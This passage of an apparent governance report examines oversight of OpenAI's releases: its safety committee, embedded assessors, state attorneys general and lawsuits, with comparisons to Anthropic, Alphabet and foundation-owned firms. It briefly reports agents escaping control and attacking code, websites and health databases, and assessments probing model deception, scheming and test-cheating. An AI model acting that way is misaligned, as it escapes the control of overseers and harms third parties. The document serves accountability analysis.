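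A few people would be enough for questions of that kind. They could compare the summaries with the raw records, sit in on launch meetings and talk to the researchers who ran the tests. US rules let the audit committee of a listed company hire its own lawyers and advisers at the company's expense, because directors can't check the accounts properly if all their information comes from the people who prepared them. Not For Private Gain argued in its November 2025 statement that the safety committee would need to be "well-resourced" to be effective, and nothing made public since suggests that it is.

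### Outside assessors inside the company

Independent testers could give the committee evidence that doesn't come from management. After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and on 12 September 2026 Altman promised them "employee-like access" at OpenAI. Ten days later OpenAI set out four areas for outside assessors to examine and seven principles for their work, including one that gives the company time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

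OpenAI, not the committee, commissioned the "embedded assessments" it announced in November. It signed the agreements with the four organizations and settled the scope with them. The table is based on the assessors' announcements and the OpenAI text quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

| Assessor | What it examines | Arrangements |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
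| Goodfire | Training runs, by analyzing what happens inside the models | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers; will also publish findings |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that its tests and monitors missed | Sets its own priorities within that run; a second assessment, of the monitors, is planned |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks | Six weeks from early December; takes no payment from OpenAI |

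Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the clearest account of the committee's role in these assessments. If Transluce objects to a redaction or a limit on its access, it first goes to its contact at OpenAI, and can then take the dispute to OpenAI's executives and the committee. If that doesn't resolve it, Transluce can approach the committee directly. The committee will also receive the complete, unredacted findings. OpenAI's protocols for the whole program cover oversight and dispute resolution, so the other three assessors may have similar terms.

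The unredacted findings could be very valuable to the committee. Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it may not publish results about such models. The committee will therefore learn things about internal models that the public won't, and these are the models over which its authority is least certain.

OpenAI still controls much of the process. It approves Transluce's staff and decides whether to give Transluce more access, although Transluce will publish its requests and which ones OpenAI refused. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavorable, and Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) called this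 right to describe the limits of its work essential to the deal.

Critics say this falls well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an unapproved employee contacts an Apollo assessor, the assessor must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. The critics are right about the promise, since Transluce itself writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. The limits on conversations matter most for the committee, because a worried employee is often the first to know that a test went wrong.

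Even with these limits, the assessors can find problems that tests of a finished model would miss. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the problems behind the Hugging Face attack arose long before any release. The new assessments cover training and internal use, where part-time directors are least likely to notice problems on their own.

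These outside assessments don't replace a staff. They deal mainly with models that deceive or escape control, whereas the committee is also responsible for overseeing the risk of biological weapons and chatbots' effects on mental health. They are also slow compared with OpenAI's releases. Apollo's assessment will last until about March 2027, and OpenAI released two major models between early September and the end of November 2026. An assessor who hopes for a second contract may also hesitate to press the company hard. Transluce expects to return for a fuller assessment in early 2027, on terms it has not yet agreed with OpenAI.

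The committee could avoid that last problem by choosing assessors itself, paying them with the Foundation's money, and using the Support and Services Agreement to get them access. It would then decide which questions they asked, and the assessors would depend on the committee for their next contract.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that such assessments "may not amount to much" if the findings have little influence on decisions. Transluce's published terms don't require OpenAI to delay a release until the findings are ready, nor do they require the committee to respond to them. But the committee could, without anyone's permission, hold back the next major model until it has read the results of Transluce's six-week assessment, which ends in mid-January 2027.

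## Who can hold the Foundation to account

If the Safety and Security Committee approved a dangerous model, or management released one that the committee had halted, someone outside OpenAI would have to act. Stockholders can sue the company's directors in some circumstances, but they do so as investors, not on the public's behalf.

*Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) argues that the leading AI companies, despite their different legal structures, all choose money over mission when the two conflict. That is too sweeping, since OpenAI dropped a planned release in September 2026 after poor results on alignment tests. But if the argument is even partly right, someone outside OpenAI needs to be able to enforce its internal controls.

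### Why the public cannot sue

The Foundation's beneficiaries are the public, but courts normally leave suits against a charity's directors to the attorney general. Otherwise, anyone who disliked a decision could sue, and charities would have to spend money defending themselves.

California law makes a few exceptions. A charity's own directors and officers can sue over misuse of its assets, and so can anyone with a contractual or property interest in those assets. The attorney general can also authorize a private person to sue in the state's name. OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, so some of these rules may not apply to it. If they do, Zico Kolter or Paul Christiano could sue the Foundation's other directors without anyone's permission. Either would probably resign first, but the possibility of a lawsuit gives them some leverage.

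### What the attorneys general can do

Under California's charity supervision law, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is primarily responsible for ensuring that charities follow their articles of incorporation and for protecting their assets. He can investigate, demand records, and ask a court to stop a breach of duty or remove directors. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents the Foundation's beneficiaries in that state.

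These powers are hard to use against a single release. Bonta would have to show that the Foundation's directors were breaching their duty, not just that he would have decided differently. Judges are reluctant to overrule directors who gathered the facts, considered them and had no conflict of interest. If the committee had read the test results, asked for more safeguards and then approved the model, the state would probably lose.

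The states also have little experience with this kind of work. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Delaware helped keep OpenAI from turning into a typical for-profit company* reports that Jennings hired a New York law firm and financial analysts to help her fraud and consumer protection director negotiate with OpenAI. Her spokesperson told the paper that such interventions are rare and usually involve nonprofit hospitals.

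California has an economic interest in OpenAI's success. The memorandum with California Attorney General Bonta opens by crediting OpenAI with thousands of jobs and over $1 billion a year in benefits to the state's economy, and the first commitment in it is to keep both headquarters in California. Orson Aguilar, a member of the coalition that petitioned Bonta, told CalMatters that the deal showed how much influence a corporation can have. His worry was reasonable in October 2025, but Bonta sued OpenAI a year later.

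### What a court could enforce

The memorandum is a contract, and the Superior Court in San Francisco settles disputes about it. The memorandum sets no penalties, so the state would mainly ask a judge to order OpenAI to do what it promised.

Only the attorney general and the Foundation are parties to the memorandum, although many of its promises concern the company. If the company stopped sending Kolter its board papers, the state would have to sue the Foundation, which could then use its control over the company to fix the problem.

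The memorandum guarantees that the committee can halt a release, but it doesn't require the committee to do so. Suppose the committee halts a model on Monday and management announces that it will release it on Friday anyway. The state could show a judge a written promise, a clear breach and a risk of harm that money could not repair later. The judge could issue a temporary order within days. But if the committee had approved the model, nobody would have broken that promise, and the state would need another legal ground to stop the release.

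Delaware Attorney General Jennings set out the state's conditions in a statement, not in a memorandum agreed with OpenAI. To enforce them, she would therefore probably rely on her general powers over charities and on the fact that OpenAI made these commitments so that she would not object.

Bonta could also challenge the recapitalization itself if OpenAI had hidden something important from him. He agreed not to object to it on the condition that OpenAI had given him accurate and complete information, and he reserved all his rights. But he can't rewrite the memorandum alone, and ending it takes the consent of both sides.

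This limits what the coalition can get from Bonta. In a press release from the Economic Security Project, coalition member Teri Olle called on him to "step in and revisit his agreement with OpenAI". He could negotiate stricter terms, perhaps by threatening to sue, but he would need OpenAI's agreement.

### Notice, meetings and experts

The memorandum also gives the state several ways to follow what OpenAI is doing.

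| Tool | What the state gets | Use against a release planned for next week |
|---|---|---|
| Advance notice | 21 days' warning before the Foundation consents to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, weaker Class N rights or moving a headquarters out of California | None, because a release is not on the list |
| Meetings | Two a year with the Foundation's Mission & Strategy Committee; four a year with senior people from the company, or more "as needed" | The state can ask for an urgent meeting but can't order a delay |
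| Paid experts | The Foundation pays for experts to review transactions that require the 21 days' notice | None, because the state would have to pay for experts on the model itself |
| Public report | At least one a year on the company's progress toward its mission | None, unless an earlier report revealed a problem |

The 21 days give the state time to go to court, but no right to refuse. The notice must include all the material facts, and the period doesn't start until it does, so OpenAI can't use up the time with a vague letter. Not For Private Gain says the attorney general can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense, but that is true only for these transactions.

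The regular meetings are too infrequent to catch every release. OpenAI released three major models between early July and the end of November 2026, so two could easily fall between one quarterly meeting and the next. The memorandum also doesn't require anyone from the Safety and Security Committee to attend. Not For Private Gain found no public information about how often the meetings happen or what participants discuss.

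The state could help most by telling the committee what it learns. If an employee told Bonta's office that managers had hidden a bad test result, his staff could call Kolter the same day, and the committee could halt the release without a court order. This would be faster than a lawsuit, and the state would not have to prove anything first.

### The first yearly report

The company must publish a report at least once a year showing its progress toward the mission. If the first year began with the recapitalization, the first report was due by 28 October 2026. OpenAI could argue that one report in each calendar year is enough, which would give it until the end of December. Not For Private Gain found no report in September, and none seems to have appeared by early December. The public policy agenda that OpenAI (2026) published in June covers what it wants from policymakers, not its own progress.

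There is therefore no official account of what the committee did in its first year under the new structure. The report may not provide one when it comes out, because the memorandum doesn't require it to mention the committee. OpenAI could probably meet the memorandum's requirements with a list of scientific discoveries and user numbers.

Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to cover eight topics. Four concern the committee: which decisions count as "safety and security", how it has used its power, what staff and money it has, and how it learned of safety incidents. The group also asked for specific numbers on the committee's resources, so that readers could compare years.

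If OpenAI published nothing, Bonta could ask the court in San Francisco to order a report. Getting a court to order a more informative report would be much harder, because the memorandum requires so little. He could still ask for the missing details at the quarterly meetings, but the public might not learn the answers.

### Two outside reviews

In the absence of an official report, the public has to rely mainly on two reviews by OpenAI's critics.

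Not For Private Gain's September 2026 review compares each of 20 commitments in the agreements with what is publicly known. Three of its five authors work at Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and the other two at Encode. They consider the restructuring "a major loss for the public" but want the surviving safeguards to work.

| Rating | Commitments | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 | Headquarters in California; the Foundation's Class N stock; the committee's power to halt releases |
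| Presumed compliant | 8 | The committee's contractual approval right; meetings with the attorneys general |
| Partially compliant | 1 | Reducing risks to teenagers and others |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | The mission-only rule; resources for the Foundation; independent directors |
| Uncertain or too early to judge | 3 | The company's board committees; the second nonprofit-only director; the yearly report |

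The review did not find that OpenAI had clearly broken any commitment, but it could confirm compliance with only five of the 20. "Presumed compliant" mostly means that the review found no sign of a breach. It could confirm the committee's use of its power only because Kolter had testified about it in a lawsuit. Christiano's appointment soon afterwards settled the question of the second director.

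The *OpenAI Report Card* of October 2026 grades OpenAI on broad subjects, citing news reports and court documents. It refers to a May 2026 letter to Bonta as its authors' own, so EyesOnOpenAI, the coalition that petitioned him in 2025, seems to have written it. The coalition has grown to more than 60 California nonprofits and has never accepted OpenAI's current structure.

On board governance, the card's verdict is that OpenAI met the minimum requirements but not their intent. That is fair, given how far the two boards overlap. Some of its other claims go further than the evidence:

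- The card claims that the agreement and the law require OpenAI to put its mission ahead of profits. For the company's directors, that is true only in safety and security matters.
- It claims that the memorandum requires the Foundation to staff the safety committee properly. The memorandum requires the company to supply what the Foundation reasonably needs and doesn't mention staff for the committee. Neglecting the committee could still breach the Foundation directors' duty to the mission, but that is a separate argument.
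- It claims that OpenAI removed safety from the nonprofit's mission as part of the restructuring. The change was in a tax form, as Willison showed in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (2026), and not in the certificate.
- Its summary says that OpenAI has dissolved four safety teams since then, but its own longer account spreads these closures over about two years. OpenAI closed two of the teams, Superalignment and AGI Readiness, in 2024.

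EyesOnOpenAI has also asked Bonta to look into OpenAI's contract with Cerebras. According to ArcaMax, the group argued in its letter that California's rule on self-dealing by charity directors covers the contract because Altman and others held shares in Cerebras. It's doubtful that the rule applies, because the Foundation is a Delaware corporation and the customer was apparently the company, not the charity. But Bonta can ask how OpenAI approved the contract even if the rule doesn't apply.

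### California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack

In September 2026 Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and at the end of the month he served a subpoena on OpenAI. On 16 November he sued the Foundation and the company in San Francisco.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment, broke its internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards. It also describes attacks by OpenAI's agents on code databases, informational websites and foreign government databases of health information.

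According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The complaint accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If that is true, Bonta has little reason to expect frank answers at the quarterly meetings.

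OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit seemed to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). He also pointed to the detailed technical and independent reports OpenAI had published. Those reports count in OpenAI's favor, but they don't address the allegation that it withheld details of dozens of other incidents.

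The complaint's title page cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, which apply to any business. Bonta can therefore win without proving that the Foundation's directors neglected the mission, but the court could also decide the whole case without ruling on whether the committee did its job. Because he sued the Foundation as well as the company, a court order could bind both.

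Bonta wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both defendants, the total would be $400,000. If it instead counted each misled user as a violation, a million users would bring the total to $5 billion. The complaint also seeks any profits OpenAI made from the alleged violations.

Court-ordered changes could matter more than the money. A judge could, for example, require OpenAI to monitor every test of a model's hacking ability, including tests of models it never releases, where the committee's authority is least certain. But Bonta sued four months after the attack, and the case could take years. News reports of his demands don't mention halting any particular model.

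### Fines under SB 53

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, lets the state fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, including for breaking its own published safety framework. The fine alone would hardly deter a company of OpenAI's size from releasing a valuable model. A finding that OpenAI had broken the law would probably hurt it more, especially shortly before a stock market listing.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, has twice accused OpenAI of breaking the law. In February 2026 it argued that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required for a model with High cybersecurity capability. OpenAI replied that the extra safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods, and that it believed this model could not. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording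 was "ambiguous".

The second accusation concerned Astra. According to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including one on losing control of its models, and the Midas Project said OpenAI had not done so.

The first dispute shows a weakness in the law. OpenAI writes the rules that the state can fine it for breaking, so it can lower its risk of being fined by writing them loosely. A law that set its own minimum safeguards would avoid this, though lawmakers would struggle to keep them up to date. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI asked Governor Gavin Newsom to strengthen SB 53 with shutdown controls and independent audits, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*.

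SB 53 doesn't give the state the power to approve models before release. If Bonta learned that OpenAI was about to break its own framework, he could try to stop it under the unfair competition law, which lets courts forbid unlawful business practices. He would need evidence before the launch, and OpenAI would probably argue that he had misread the framework.

### Other investigations

Florida's Attorney General sued OpenAI in June 2026 and also named the Foundation as a defendant. The complaint accuses OpenAI and Altman of putting speed and commercial gain ahead of users' safety. That same month, 42 state attorneys general were investigating OpenAI's user safety, data practices and protection of children (Stan, 2026, *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*). By mid-November, at least eight states had sued over harm to ChatGPT's users, Boone reported.

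The *OpenAI Report Card* also lists several federal inquiries. On 14 October the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards. The House Oversight Committee has opened an investigation, and ten state attorneys general have asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to examine Altman's business dealings before OpenAI goes public.

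None of these bodies is responsible for enforcing the Foundation's mission, but many of them can demand documents and testimony, which could expose failures in the Foundation's oversight. The Federal Trade Commission could also act if OpenAI misled consumers about its safety checks, for example by advertising a committee review that had not taken place.

### Musk v. Altman

Elon Musk's lawsuit tested whether a private person can enforce OpenAI's charitable purpose. Musk, a founder and early donor, sued in federal court in California in 2024. His central claim was that his gifts had created a charitable trust, requiring OpenAI to use the money for the purpose he intended. He argued that Altman and others broke that trust by building a business for private profit.

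The trust claim was a way around the rule that bars the public from suing. An ordinary ChatGPT user has no special connection to the nonprofit's assets, but a donor who attached conditions to a gift may have one. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused in March 2025 to block the restructuring before trial, but she later let the trust claim go to a jury.

OpenAI (2025) countersued, calling Musk's offer for the nonprofit's assets a "fake takeover bid" meant to disrupt its business. Musk owned a competing AI company, xAI, so he stood to gain if his lawsuit weakened OpenAI. His claim could still have been right, but the law is wary of letting private people speak for a charity's beneficiaries because a rival could use such a lawsuit to slow down a competitor, whatever the effect on the charity.

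The case went to trial in the spring of 2026. In May the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and Gonzalez Rogers accepted that finding and ruled for OpenAI. Musk said he would appeal. The verdict did not settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its purpose, or whether gifts like Musk's can create a trust that a donor may enforce.

Even if Musk had won, not many other people could have brought a similar case, because few donors gave OpenAI large sums in its early years and fewer still could pay for years of litigation. The trial also dealt with decisions OpenAI had made long before, so it offers little guidance on whether a donor could stop a release planned for the following week.

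The lawsuit did produce evidence that the states' agreements had not, including Kolter's testimony about the committee and documents about directors' investments. Both outside reviews rely on material from the case. Bonta and Jennings may have already learned some of it in meetings with OpenAI, but they had not told the public.

Musk lost because he sued too late, but California gives its attorney general ten years to sue over a breach of charitable trust. Bonta or a successor could therefore still bring a case in the mid-2030s over what the Foundation's directors did in 2026.

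## How other companies are controlled by trusts and foundations

Anthropic, the OpenAI rival that makes Claude, also has a trust that investors don't choose, which elects most of its directors. Unlike the OpenAI Foundation, the trust is not a charity, and no attorney general negotiated its terms. Outside AI, foundations and charitable trusts have controlled drug makers, breweries and a chocolate company for decades.

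### The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, like OpenAI's company, but it has no nonprofit parent. In 2023 it issued special Class T shares to a new Long-Term Benefit Trust. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), these shares let the trustees elect a growing number of directors over time. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before it offered shares to the public, Anthropic states that the Class T shares pay no dividends and that it intends the trustees to be "financially disinterested".

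Anthropic's trust has five seats, one of which is vacant. The four trustees are Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

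In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought the trust looked like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. That matters less for the trust than it would for OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, because the trustees choose directors and don't review each model before launch. They would still need some expertise to tell whether those directors were asking the right questions.

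Anthropic's trustees serve one-year terms that can be renewed without limit, and they choose new trustees by majority vote, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). They must give advance notice of an appointment to the nominating committee of Anthropic's board. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, sits on that committee, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report published by KSL. The notice doesn't give her a veto, but it gives her a chance to object to someone who will help choose her supervisors.

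Stock exchange rules normally keep executives off a company's nominating committee. Anthropic is exempt because its trust controls the board, so the trust, which is meant to restrain management, has also removed one of the usual limits on it. OpenAI's agreement with California would keep executives off its nominating committee even after the company listed its shares.

Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, also left the trust in August 2026 to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*. Trustees who might want a job at Anthropic have a personal reason to stay on good terms with its managers, even if they own none of its stock, though there is no evidence that Cuéllar was too lenient as a trustee. Requiring trustees to wait a year or two before joining the company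 would mostly solve this problem.

### Which directors the trust elects

Anthropic's board has seven seats. The trust elects four directors and can remove them, though one of the four seats has an additional approval requirement. Stockholders elect the other three, but the company's seven founders control that vote through a single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the votes.

Everyone who bought Anthropic's ordinary Class A shares, including the public, shares the remaining 49.9%. If most of the founders can't agree on how to vote the Class F share, its votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The Class F share disappears once the group that holds it has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

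Anthropic also has Class N shares, but they carry no vote on general matters, while OpenAI's carry the power to appoint directors. Amazon and Google hold Anthropic's Class N shares. After the listing, Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic and Google owned 13.4%.

The trust has a majority only if it fills all four of its seats. In early October 2026 it had filled three, with Netflix cofounder Reed Hastings, former White House official Chris Liddell and Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan, according to an analysis of the company's charter in *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). The fourth seat had been empty since May. The board therefore had three directors elected by the trust and three elected by stockholders, and the charter then in force let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break a tie. If the two groups had disagreed about a dangerous model, Amodei could have decided the matter.

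A vacancy can't cause this problem at OpenAI, because the Foundation appoints every director.

### Whether stockholders can change the trust

AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* showed that an earlier charter let the holders of 85% of the voting power, excluding the trust's own shares, change the trust's stock. By autumn 2026 the charter required the trust's consent to turn its Class T share into an ordinary one, and loops found nothing else in it that would let stockholders override the trust.

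An agreement separate from the charter governs the trust, and Anthropic had not published it by early October. When Anthropic first described the trust in 2023, it wrote that sufficiently large majorities of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent.

The public can't assemble such a majority against the founders. Mowshowitz reads the share-offering documents as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. Employees other than the founders receive Class E shares, which vote only on certain matters, probably including changes to the trust.

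If that reading is right, the trust is well protected from investors but not from the people it oversees. In November 2023, OpenAI's employees had no vote but defeated its nonprofit board by threatening to leave. Anthropic has given its employees a vote, which they could use to remove trustees who are incompetent or who want to slow the company down, whereas OpenAI's employees would have to rely on pressure again.

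### Whether the trust can stop a release

Anthropic's trust can "block important decisions", according to Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article. But the share-offering documents suggest a more limited role, because they give the trust no authority over daily management or strategy, as Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) notes.

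Both descriptions could be partly right. Anthropic must tell the trust in advance about certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. The trustees can then try to block the action, but only through the board, by asking their directors to oppose it and replacing any who refuse.

Suppose Anthropic's trustees learn on Monday that the company will release a model on Friday, and they think the model is too dangerous. They can advise the board to wait. If the four directors they appointed agree, those directors can outvote the other three. If the four don't agree, the trustees have to find replacements who can understand the evidence and vote by Friday. In the same situation, OpenAI's committee could halt the release directly.

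It isn't clear that a release decision would reach Anthropic's board. Kevin Frazier, who runs a program on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement for the board to decide on releases. The board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Narasimhan and Liddell, but there is no public sign that it can veto releases, as OpenAI's committee can.

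Anthropic's directors also have a looser duty than OpenAI's, because they may consider stockholders' financial interests even in safety decisions. They could therefore reject a three-month safety delay partly because it would cost too much.

The trust does have one useful power over safety information. Since April 2026, it has been able to request an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports and approve the reviewers, according to Signal and Syntax's *Anthropic updates its Responsible Scaling Policy to expand external review* (2026). At OpenAI, management chose the outside assessors. But Anthropic wrote the policy that gives the trust this power and can revise it, and a critical review would not by itself stop a release.

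### A developer with no trust or foundation

Alphabet, which owns Google and the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, is a useful baseline. It is an ordinary Delaware corporation and has not become a public benefit corporation. It last restated its charter in June 2022, according to its *Certificate of Incorporation* (2022). Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold just over half of the votes through shares with ten votes each.

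The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that DeepMind's founders had spent years asking Google for more independence through a separate legal structure, and that Google had ended the talks. Google's management therefore decides whether to release a model, under Google's own safety policies.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Alphabet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds control | The OpenAI Foundation | The trust, through most board seats; the founders, in general stockholder votes | Page and Brin |
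| Their financial stake | About 22–23% (calculated) | Trust: none. Founders: roughly 10% (calculated) | Roughly 6% |
| Power over directors | The Foundation appoints all nine and can remove them | The trust elects four of seven; the founders control the vote for the other three | The founders can elect the whole board |
| Direct veto over releases | Yes, through the Safety and Security Committee | None known | None outside the company |
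| Outside enforcement of the mission | Two attorneys general, under charity law and their agreements with OpenAI | Stockholders, who can sue over the duty to balance | No public mission to enforce |

The state can also enforce general laws, such as those on consumer protection and AI safety, against all three companies, regardless of their structure.

Anthropic's design is better in one important respect, because its trust would lose no money if a delay lowered the company's value, whereas the OpenAI Foundation would. Anthropic has put 846.8 million of its shares, worth about $70 billion at the offering price, into a charitable fund that is separate from the trust. The trustees therefore don't have to choose between caution and money for good causes. OpenAI could copy this by moving the Foundation's ordinary shares into an independent charity and letting the Foundation keep its Class N stock.

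The weakness of Anthropic's design is that nobody outside the company represents the public. The trust agreement lets the company and some large, long-term stockholders enforce the trust, but these are mostly the people the trust is meant to restrain. Willison (2026) pointed out that Anthropic is not a nonprofit, so it doesn't have to file the yearly public tax documents that charities do. Its stock market listing partly makes up for this, because the company must now publish regular accounts. Anyone with $2 million of its stock, or about 24,000 shares at the offering price, can also sue if the directors fail to balance the mission with profit.

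### Danish industrial foundations

AI companies have used these structures for only a few years, but industrial foundations have controlled Danish companies for much longer. An industrial foundation is a nonprofit body that has no owners and controls a business. Typically, a founder permanently gives it shares in the company, and its charter requires it to look after the company and give spare income to charity. A state agency, the Danish Business Authority, supervises these foundations and must approve changes to their charters.

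The Novo Nordisk Foundation controls Novo Nordisk, which makes the diabetes and weight-loss drugs Ozempic and Wegovy. The foundation's stake is much like the OpenAI Foundation's. Through a holding company, it owns about 28% of Novo Nordisk's capital but has about 77% of the votes.

It can do this because Novo Nordisk has two kinds of shares. The foundation holds all the A shares, which make up about 24% of the capital but have about 76% of the votes, because each A share has ten times as many votes as a B share. The foundation gets the rest of its votes from B shares that it also owns. It may not sell the A shares, so investors can't buy control. The OpenAI Foundation isn't barred from giving up its Class N stock in this way.

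In October 2025, Novo Nordisk's chair and six other directors announced that they would leave. The company had been losing ground to its American rival Eli Lilly, and the foundation that controls Novo Nordisk wanted to replace more directors, and faster, than the board did. By mid-November the foundation had made its own chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, chair of the company.

That is good evidence that a foundation with a minority of the capital can replace a board within weeks. There was no staff revolt like the one at OpenAI in 2023. But the foundation was trying to make the company more competitive, which was largely in investors' interests too. A foundation that replaced directors to delay a profitable product would probably meet more resistance.

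Foundations have also relaxed their rules when a company needed to raise money. The Carlsberg Foundation, which controls the Danish brewer, once had to own more than half of the company's capital. In 2007 it changed its charter to require only a majority of the votes, which let Carlsberg sell more shares to pay for a takeover. The foundation kept control, much as the OpenAI Foundation did when investors demanded ordinary shares.

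### What studies of foundation-owned companies found

Economists used to expect foundation-owned companies to do badly. Nobody at a foundation gets rich when the company does well, so the foundation's directors might tolerate lazy managers or wasteful projects.

Most of the evidence suggests that foundation-owned companies perform no worse than other companies. *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (Thomsen and Rose, 2004) found that foundation-owned companies on the Copenhagen stock exchange performed at least as well as other listed Danish companies. *Performance and Policy of Foundation-Owned Firms in Germany* (Herrmann and Franke, 2002) found no sign that German foundation-owned firms did worse than ordinary corporations.

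Foundation-owned companies also seem to take fewer financial risks. *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen, Børsting and colleagues, 2018) compared Danish companies with different kinds of owners. Foundations kept their stakes for longer, and the companies they owned replaced managers less often, had less debt and survived longer. Low debt probably explains part of their longer survival, because a company that owes little can get through several bad years.

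In the Danish research, about 60% of foundation-owned companies survive for 40 years, compared with about 10% of others. Supporters of foundation ownership often quote these figures, but the comparison is biased because founders give successful companies to foundations, and a company that fails after three years never becomes foundation-owned.

This effect can be large. Suppose 100 companies start in the same year, 20 of them are still alive after 20 years, and the founders of five of those 20 then give them to foundations. Whoever owns them, 60% of the surviving companies last another 20 years. Three of the five foundation-owned companies (60%) therefore reach the age of 40, compared with nine of the other 95 (about 9%). This result almost exactly matches the famous figure, even though foundation ownership made no difference in this example.

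Selection may not explain the whole gap. Researchers can compare companies of similar age, size and industry, which removes much of the bias. But they can't easily adjust for the founder's character, and a founder who gives a company away to keep it going may always have run it cautiously.

*Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership* (Hansmann and Thomsen, 2013) partly avoids this problem by comparing foundation-owned companies with each other. It covers 113 Danish companies from 2003 to 2008 and finds better financial results where there was more distance between the people running the foundation and the people running the company, for example because fewer of them sat on both boards. The distance may not have caused the better results, since a foundation may send its own directors into a company that is already in trouble. Still, the finding is a reason for concern about OpenAI, whose two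 boards share nine directors.

### The Hershey Trust's attempted sale

Milton Hershey, the chocolate maker, gave his company's stock to a charitable trust that supports a school for poor children in Hershey, Pennsylvania. In 2002 the trust owned about 31% of the company's stock and had 77% of the votes. More than half of the trust's wealth was in the company, so the trustees decided to look for a buyer and spread the money across other investments.

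When the news came out on 25 July, Hershey's share price jumped from $62.50 to $78.30. Employees and townspeople were furious. Mike Fisher, Pennsylvania's attorney general, who was also running for governor, asked a court to block the sale, arguing that it would hurt the local community. A judge temporarily blocked it in early September. Two weeks later the trustees voted ten to seven to reject a $12.5 billion offer from Wrigley, the chewing gum company, and called off the sale.

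The trustees had argued that the trust's terms allowed them to sell. The appeal court upheld the order, ruling that an attorney general may ask whether trustees are using a power against the public interest even when the trust's terms grant that power. The state legislature soon passed a law making such sales harder.

Klick and Sitkoff (2008) think the intervention was a mistake. *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* compares Hershey's share price with the wider market and estimates that blocking the sale cost stockholders $2.7 billion. The trust lost about $850 million of that, which it could have spent on needy children. The estimates are also evidence against the favorable findings from Denmark, since investors evidently thought Hershey would be worth about a quarter more without the trust in control.

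Share prices don't reflect the harm the sale would have done to people who lost their jobs. The trust also did not obviously lose out in the long run, because the food company Mondelez offered about $23 billion for Hershey in 2016, though much of the increase in Hershey's value came from a rising stock market. The stronger criticism is that Fisher seems to have put local voters ahead of the schoolchildren who were the trust's beneficiaries. California's attorney general could face the same temptation, because the state has an economic interest in OpenAI and most of the Foundation's beneficiaries can't vote there.

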